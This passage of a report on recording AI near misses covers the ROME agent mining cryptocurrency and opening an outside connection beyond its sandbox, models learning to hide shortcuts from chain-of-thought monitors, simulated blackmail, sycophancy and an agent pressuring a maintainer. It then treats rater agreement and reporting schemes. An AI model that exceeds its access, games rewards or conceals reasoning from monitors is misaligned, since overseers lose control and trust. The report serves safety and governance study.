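Harm to the public was not plausible. This was a research model, and it is hard to release a model by accident when every answer is obviously wrong. But the raters may have been exposed if they were reading its output during the run. A similar fault that affected one answer in 10,000 would have been more dangerous to users, because a tester who read 1,000 answers would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

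### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the developers of ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar tasks, learned of a problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the activity itself. Without being instructed to in any of its tasks, the agent had used the company's processors for mining and, in one case, opened a connection that could have let an outside computer bypass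 the network's defences.

The mistake was in the containment, since the developers had assumed the agent could not act outside its sandbox. The mistake exposed the company's network but no customers. The outside connection is best classified as a near miss, because it could have let an intruder in and the paper mentions no theft or damage. The mining was a small AI incident if financial loss counts as harm, because it diverted computing power and raised the developers' costs.

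If the team had blocked the traffic and closed the case as a security problem, the company would have recorded a firewall alert but not what the agent did.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitor with access only to a model's actions caught 60 per cent of one kind of cheating, while one that also had access to the reasoning caught 95 per cent. But if training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

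Google measured this effect in an existing training run whose scoring process could see the model's written reasoning. It looked for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

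Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26 per cent rise applies to their number. It would have mentioned 89 of them in its written reasoning. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioned 80 and left out 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a fall of about 10 per cent, when the actual number had risen by 26 per cent.

In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence, though from a small run, that training on the reasoning caused the change. Google found the effect by analysing the run afterwards. The run was not part of any production model, so the effect could not reach users. Exposing the reasoning during scoring should have the same effect whether the exposure is deliberate or accidental.

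Anthropic accidentally trained on written reasoning in models that it released. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviews the company's disclosures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning). The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety document that accompanies the model, disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the scoring process. The error affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of training samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic evidently knew about it by the time it published the card but released the model anyway.

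A second error, which went unnoticed for longer, exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic seems to have discovered it only after releasing those models. In its April 2026 risk update, the company acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that more capable models would need greater rigour.

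It is unclear how much these errors changed the models. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that the accidents are not the main cause. Ordinary training may have a similar effect. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in which researchers penalised a model for using the phrase "ground truth" in its outputs. The phrase almost disappeared from its reasoning too, although the model still solved the problem by reading the answer from a variable with that name. A developer can therefore lose the ability to detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning without making any technical error.

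### Whether lost detection is a precursor

Training that makes a model's reasoning less informative should be able to count as a precursor if it weakens a monitor that reads that reasoning. The monitor is a safeguard, like a backup pump at a nuclear plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may count a broken pump as a precursor even though the failure doesn't hurt anyone by itself, and the same is true of the training. For the training to count, someone has to name the accident that could result, the developer has to rely on the monitor to prevent it, and the model has to be in use somewhere the accident could happen.

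Suppose the accident is a break-in through a security flaw that an AI agent deliberately put into its company's software. The agent tries this once in six months on average, and each flaw that the monitor misses has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a break-in. If OpenAI's detection rates applied here, the monitor would miss 5 per cent of attempts when the reasoning was informative and 40 per cent when it was not. The increase in the expected number of break-ins over the six months would be

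1 × (0.40 − 0.05) × 0.01 = 0.0035,

or about 1 in 290. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the weakened monitor is a precursor.

The increase is smaller if the reasoning was never very informative. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News. The increase also depends on the other evidence available. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The reasoning was not the main clue in the ROME case, where the firewall would have raised the same alerts whatever the agent wrote.

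By this test, the loss of detection in Google's run was not a precursor, because nobody was going to use the model. Anthropic's larger error was a possible precursor, because people were using the affected models. But the increase in risk may have been small. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning when it argued that its models were safe.

If a training mistake makes a model's problems harder to detect, correcting the training code does not repair a model already trained with it, so the weakness lasts as long as that model is in use. It could also carry over to a successor if the developer trains the successor on the model's reasoning.

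| Case | What failed | How developers found it | How long it ran | Was harm plausible? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reversed reward | The signs of the reward and the drift penalty | They looked at the model after training | One training run | Not to the public; possibly to raters | Ordinary bug for the public; possible hazardous situation for raters |
| ROME | Containment of the agent | Firewall alerts, matched with training logs | On and off across several runs | Yes, to the company's own systems | Near miss; AI incident if the cost of the mining counts |
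| Google's training run | Training on written reasoning made it less informative | They analysed the run later | One small run | No, because the model was not for production | Evidence of a hazard |
| Anthropic's larger error | Scoring had access to written reasoning | Apparently an internal discovery, after two affected models were on sale | Training of at least three models | Only through misbehaviour that monitors then missed | Possible precursor, size unknown |

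### Why few such mistakes are public

A mistake that stays inside a company produces no user complaints or news stories, so databases built from press reports will rarely include it. Reporting laws don't capture many of these mistakes either. California's SB 53, for example, would not cover a leaked test or a reversed reward.

Developers also have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk update to protect commercially sensitive information. Disclosure can also damage a company's reputation, while a competitor that made the same mistake and told nobody would avoid the criticism. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for its openness but called its processes "inadequate" in the title of the same article.

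Even the published accounts are easy to miss. OpenAI's account of its reversed reward is one paragraph near the end of a paper on training methods, and the ROME account is in a section about preparing training data. Other mistakes may go unreported because the developer hasn't noticed them.

### A minimal internal record

Most mistakes in training don't need a full record. Anthropic checks its training environments, the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns, before using them. It found and fixed many problems this way, but missed some. A developer only needs to count the problems that such a check catches. It should write a full record when a mistake gets into a model that people use or were about to use, when a model in training reaches real systems, or when a safeguard or safety test becomes less reliable.

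The record could be a single page with these entries:

1. What failed, and in which training runs.
2. When the mistake began, when someone noticed it, and how.
3. How much of the training it affected.
4. Every checkpoint and released model that it affected, including later models trained on their output.
5. Who or what was exposed, including raters, staff and the company's own systems.
6. Which safeguards or tests it weakened, and whether anyone was relying on them.
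7. What stopped the harm, if harm was plausible, or "unknown".

The fourth entry matters most for mistakes like Anthropic's. An engineer who corrects the code for the next model may not realise that two earlier models with the same problem are already on sale. The sixth entry would prompt the dosing company to discard its 98 per cent score and test the assistant again with new questions.

The company also has to find the mistakes. Redwood Research suggests having someone inspect 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring process receives. If 8 per cent of all examples wrongly include the reasoning, the inspector has an over 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If only 0.01 per cent do, the chance is about 1 per cent, and the inspector would need about 30,000 examples to raise it to 95 per cent. Such rare errors are better caught by an automated test that changes only the written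 reasoning and checks whether the score changes. Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

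## Can different people apply a near-miss definition to AI consistently?

A near-miss record is only useful to others if a second reviewer with the same facts would classify the event the same way. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for AI. Studies of related questions suggest that reviewers agree well on narrow matters of fact, such as which job an AI system was doing, but poorly on how serious a harm was. Deciding whether harm was plausible is more like rating how serious a harm was than settling a narrow matter of fact.

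A definition is "operational" if people can apply it in practice. For near misses, it would have to meet four conditions:

1. Its criteria are observable. A reviewer can check whether an agent sent a delete command to a live database, but not whether it "nearly caused a disaster".
2. Trained reviewers who work separately usually give the same answer.
3. Reviewers can get the information they need.
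4. It produces few enough reports for someone to read them.

From the definition "an event that could have caused harm and did not", people can understand what to look for, but they need further rules to apply it consistently. The OECD merged near misses into its hazard category for much the same reason.

### How well reviewers agree

CSET's annotators classified 100 entries in the AI Incident Database by answering the question "Was harm caused, or was it a near miss?", with no further definition. According to the database's *CSETv0*, they recorded harm in 41 cases, a near miss in 15, and "unclear" in 44. The true share of near misses could therefore be anything from 15 to 59 per cent. Two annotators classified each entry independently, but *CSETv0* does not report how often they agreed. Some of the 44 may be unclear because the press reports left out the outcome, which a better definition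 would not fix.

The same annotators also recorded whether anyone had died, and answered "yes" in 8 cases, "no" in 92 and "unclear" in none. The rule was to answer "no" if there was no evidence of a death. This default makes answers consistent without making them right. It would be dangerous for near misses, because every event with an injury that journalists did not report would be classified as a near miss.

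Percentages can exaggerate agreement. Suppose two reviewers each label 15 of 100 events as near misses, and nine of those are the same events. They agree on 88 events, the nine near misses and 79 others. But two people who each picked 15 events at random would agree on about 74.5 per cent (0.15² + 0.85²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

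= (0.88 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.53 is the less misleading figure here, because the reviewers agreed on only nine of the 21 events that either of them called a near miss.

Three studies from 2026 report kappas for agreement between human reviewers of AI incidents. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, two researchers checked a language model's lists of the work tasks involved in 100 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues had three or four people decide whether database entries matched a precisely worded question. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two experts rated ten incidents.

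| What reviewers decided | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model had correctly identified the tasks involved | 0.89 | *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* |
| Whether an entry matched a question about chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| Whether an entry matched a question about injuries from self-driving cars | 0.56 | Mengesha and colleagues |
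| Which risk level of the EU's AI Act applied | 0.56 | MIT |
| How severe each of ten types of harm was | 0.31 | MIT |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The two researchers with the highest score were responding to the same suggested answers, which probably helped them agree. MIT's score of 0.31 is a weighted kappa that treats a one-step disagreement as minor, so it is low even by a lenient measure, although it comes from only ten incidents.

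Mengesha and colleagues also scored parts of each judgement separately. Their reviewers agreed well on whether the right kind of harm had occurred (0.80 for cars, 0.87 for chatbots), but less well on whether the entry concerned the right people or conversations (0.67 for cars, 0.51 for chatbots). Anyone who writes a near-miss definition should therefore require reviewers to state who was at risk as well as what could have happened to them.

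### Whether language models are more consistent

Language models may agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) found that, in labelling 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents, a model agreed with each of two annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. An earlier tool did less well at rating severity. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that about 20 per cent of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's.

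Clearer instructions seem to help. In MIT's pilot, four of eight models at first agreed with the experts' joint view of the EU risk level less often than expected by chance. The team added five clarifications to the instructions, after which Claude Opus 4.6 did at least as well as the human baseline on all five classification schemes. But Opus 4.6 had proposed those clarifications after reading the reasoning behind the models' ratings of the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new incidents. MIT plans a larger study.

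A model can also be consistently wrong. If it applies the wrong meaning of "plausibly", it will repeat that error across thousands of entries, whereas the mistakes of many human reviewers might partly cancel out.

### How the OECD's monitor decides

The largest set of AI hazard labels comes from language models. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method it introduced in November 2024:

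1. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on those that involve AI, about 1,000 events a day.
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, uses a short summary to label the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same models label each article from its text. If the articles' labels differ, the event takes the most common one.
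4. Another model writes a description and looks for duplicates among the ten most similar entries.

These models are now old, and newer ones might do better. The OECD's description gives a yield of around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, and doesn't report how often the labels are right.

The vote among articles could go wrong because newspapers often reprint the same agency story. Suppose ten newspapers reprint a story that a self-driving car ran a red light and nobody was hurt, while an eleventh reports that a cyclist was taken to hospital. The vote is ten to one for "hazard", but the correct label is "incident". If the eleventh article appears more than four days after the event, the monitor will probably create a second entry and leave the first unchanged.

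Even a low error rate matters when most news is irrelevant. If 30 of the 1,000 daily events belong in the monitor, and the models include all of them and 2 per cent of the other 970, about 19 entries will be wrong, or roughly 40 per cent of the day's total. The real error rate is unknown, but Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor includes trend stories and accounts of possible weaknesses. It also doesn't label near misses separately, so nobody can tell how many of its 5,312 hazards were near misses.

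### A general definition or a list of triggers

An organisation can give people a general definition and trust their judgement, or list the events they must report. Wei and Heim are unsure which would suit AI, but they insist that thresholds be clear.

Relying on judgement leads to inconsistent reporting. Suppose two companies each have the same 100 borderline events. One reads "could plausibly cause harm" broadly and reports 80, and the other reads it strictly and reports 20. A regulator might conclude that the first company is four times as dangerous as the second. Vague wording also helps companies that want to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules on which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. Some denied that a problem concerned safety, and one of them later recalled vehicles because of that problem.

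Lists of specific reportable events leave much less room for disagreement. Europe's aviation rules partly rely on such a list, which includes events such as an engine fire. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites World Health Organization rules that require countries to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Simple events also seem more likely to be reported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported, though it probably helps that many different people can report them.

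A list covers only the events its writers thought of. A list from 2023 would probably not have included an AI agent that invents several people to pressure a software maintainer, as happened in July 2026. Exact wording can also create loopholes. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

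A combination is best: a short list, plus an open category for anything else that worries a reviewer. Someone should read the open category regularly and add recurring events to the list. A list for an AI developer might begin with these:

- An agent attempts a destructive action without permission, and a safeguard or another person stops it.
- A model under test contacts a real person or enters an outside system.
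- Someone discovers that a safeguard was off while people were using the model.
- The developer withdraws a model or feature because of its behaviour.
- A model gives usable help with a weapon that could kill many people.

The first four need little interpretation, while the fifth needs an expert to decide what "usable" means. Some questions in CSET's later scheme are similarly concrete. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* includes questions about whether an event was a test in controlled conditions and whether the system was in users' hands. Reviewers can usually answer both without imagining what might have happened.

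Even this list could produce too many reports. If the first trigger fires 200 times a week and each full report takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. Automatic counts are enough for routine blocks, but a developer shouldn't rely on automatic detection alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

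### A trial on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues combined triggers with judgement in a framework of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI event needs an international response. The possible results are "escalate", "alert" and "discard". Three triggers lead straight to escalation, whether or not anyone has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and the developer's loss of control. The last criterion is whether a near miss has revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

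They tried the framework on ten cases and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The near-miss criterion worked as intended on an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was low, but criminals could have done far more harm with the same access, so they classified the case as alert.

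The order of the criteria matters because the framework's first test is whether AI was a cause. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin failed that test because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Excluding such cases is reasonable when deciding on an international response, but it would be a poor rule for keeping records. If investigators later found that a chatbot had helped, the plot might turn out to be a serious near miss that nobody had recorded.

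Two of the escalations also depended on judgement. These cases, involving deepfakes and psychological harm, passed the severity test, which requires level 4 or 5, after the team assessed many small harms together. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category on the numerical scale, and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Because they applied their own framework, the trial shows that it can be used, but not that people outside the team would get the same ten results.

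### Whether anyone would report

A consistent definition achieves little if companies don't share their near misses. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for sharing them. It worries that companies would interpret vague mandatory rules differently, and warns that they will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. An ordinary near miss in a hospital or office would be covered only if it revealed one of these.

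The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over 2 million reports since it began in 1975. According to Wei and Heim, it succeeded partly because NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The industry also helped design it.

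American railways copied the model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies (3 per cent) joined, though their share of rail traffic may differ. Some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. So a neutral host and a promise of confidentiality are not enough to ensure wide participation. AI may be closer to rail than to aviation, since developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the people affected work in many industries. Some aviation programmes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in AI companies.

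Gomez and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from developers' reluctance. They argue that reporting should be compulsory because developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. A law could partly reconcile the two positions by requiring reports of a few clearly defined events that are too dangerous to wait on, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, and leaving other near misses to a voluntary scheme that protects those who report. Wei and Heim describe a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt.

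The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that about a quarter of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses as of 31 August 2026. But a country can qualify with a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling incidents, even if its rules don't cover near misses, so the number that do cover them is unclear and could be well below six.

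### A decision procedure

The following procedure breaks the judgement into smaller questions, each with its own written answer.

1. Name the harm, and who would have suffered it.
2. Trace the path. Write down what actually happened, whether it reached real people or systems, and which steps were still missing.
3. Record what stopped it: a safeguard, chance, or "unknown".
4. Judge what remained. List the safeguards that could still have prevented the harm, with a rough probability if there is data for one.
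5. State confidence as high, medium or low, with the date and the fact most likely to change the answer.

The label then follows from the answers. If the harm occurred, the event is an AI incident. It is a near miss if real people or systems were exposed, harm was plausible, and there is evidence that no harm occurred. If only that evidence is missing, the label is "outcome unknown". If nobody was exposed, the finding is either evidence of a hazard or just a bug.

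The table applies the procedure to five events from earlier sections.

| Event | Harm, and to whom | How far it got | What stopped it | What remained | Label and confidence | Where careful judges could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update | Users give up treatment they need | Most users had it for three to five days | Unknown; the rollback only ended the exposure | Users' own judgement, and their doctors | Outcome unknown; high | Whether flattery that feeds someone's anger or doubts is already a harm |
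| Criminals' plan to exploit a software flaw, which Google discovered | Break-ins at many organisations | An exploit and a plan, but no known attack | Unknown; perhaps Google's warning, perhaps the criminals' mistakes | The targets' other defences | Near miss; medium | Whether preparing an attack is an event or still only a hazard |
| Malicious code submitted during a UK government test | People install the code | It reached a real maintainer | The maintainer's refusal | Only checks by the people who might install it | Near miss; high | Whether deceiving the maintainer was itself a harm |
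| Blackmail in a simulated office | An executive is blackmailed | Only fictional people were involved | The design of the test | Nothing to judge, as nobody was exposed | Evidence of a hazard; high | How much a contrived scenario reveals about real use |
| OpenAI's reversed reward | Raters have to read explicit text | One training run | The run ended, and researchers then saw the fault | Nothing known to protect the raters | Bug for the public, high; possible hazardous situation for raters, low | Whether raters saw the text, and whether reading it harms them |

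In three of the five rows, the judges could differ over what counts as harm. More investigation won't settle that, but an organisation can decide in advance whether, say, deceiving a stranger counts. To resolve the disagreement about whether the raters saw the text, a reviewer can ask them. Separate answers let a reviewer tell these disagreements apart.

Separate questions also make full agreement harder to reach. If two reviewers agree 90 per cent of the time on each of five independent questions, they agree on all five only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Reviewers who answer a question differently may still choose the same label, so a test should measure agreement on both the label and each answer.

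An organisation could run such a test with little effort. Two reviewers would separately classify the same 100 events. To judge whether harm was plausible, they would read accounts that stop before the outcome. If each reviewer classifies about half the events as near misses and they agree on 80, kappa is 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.44 to 0.76. With only ten events and the same rate of agreement, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 1. The organisation could then rewrite the questions that caused the most disagreement and repeat the test on events the reviewers had not seen.
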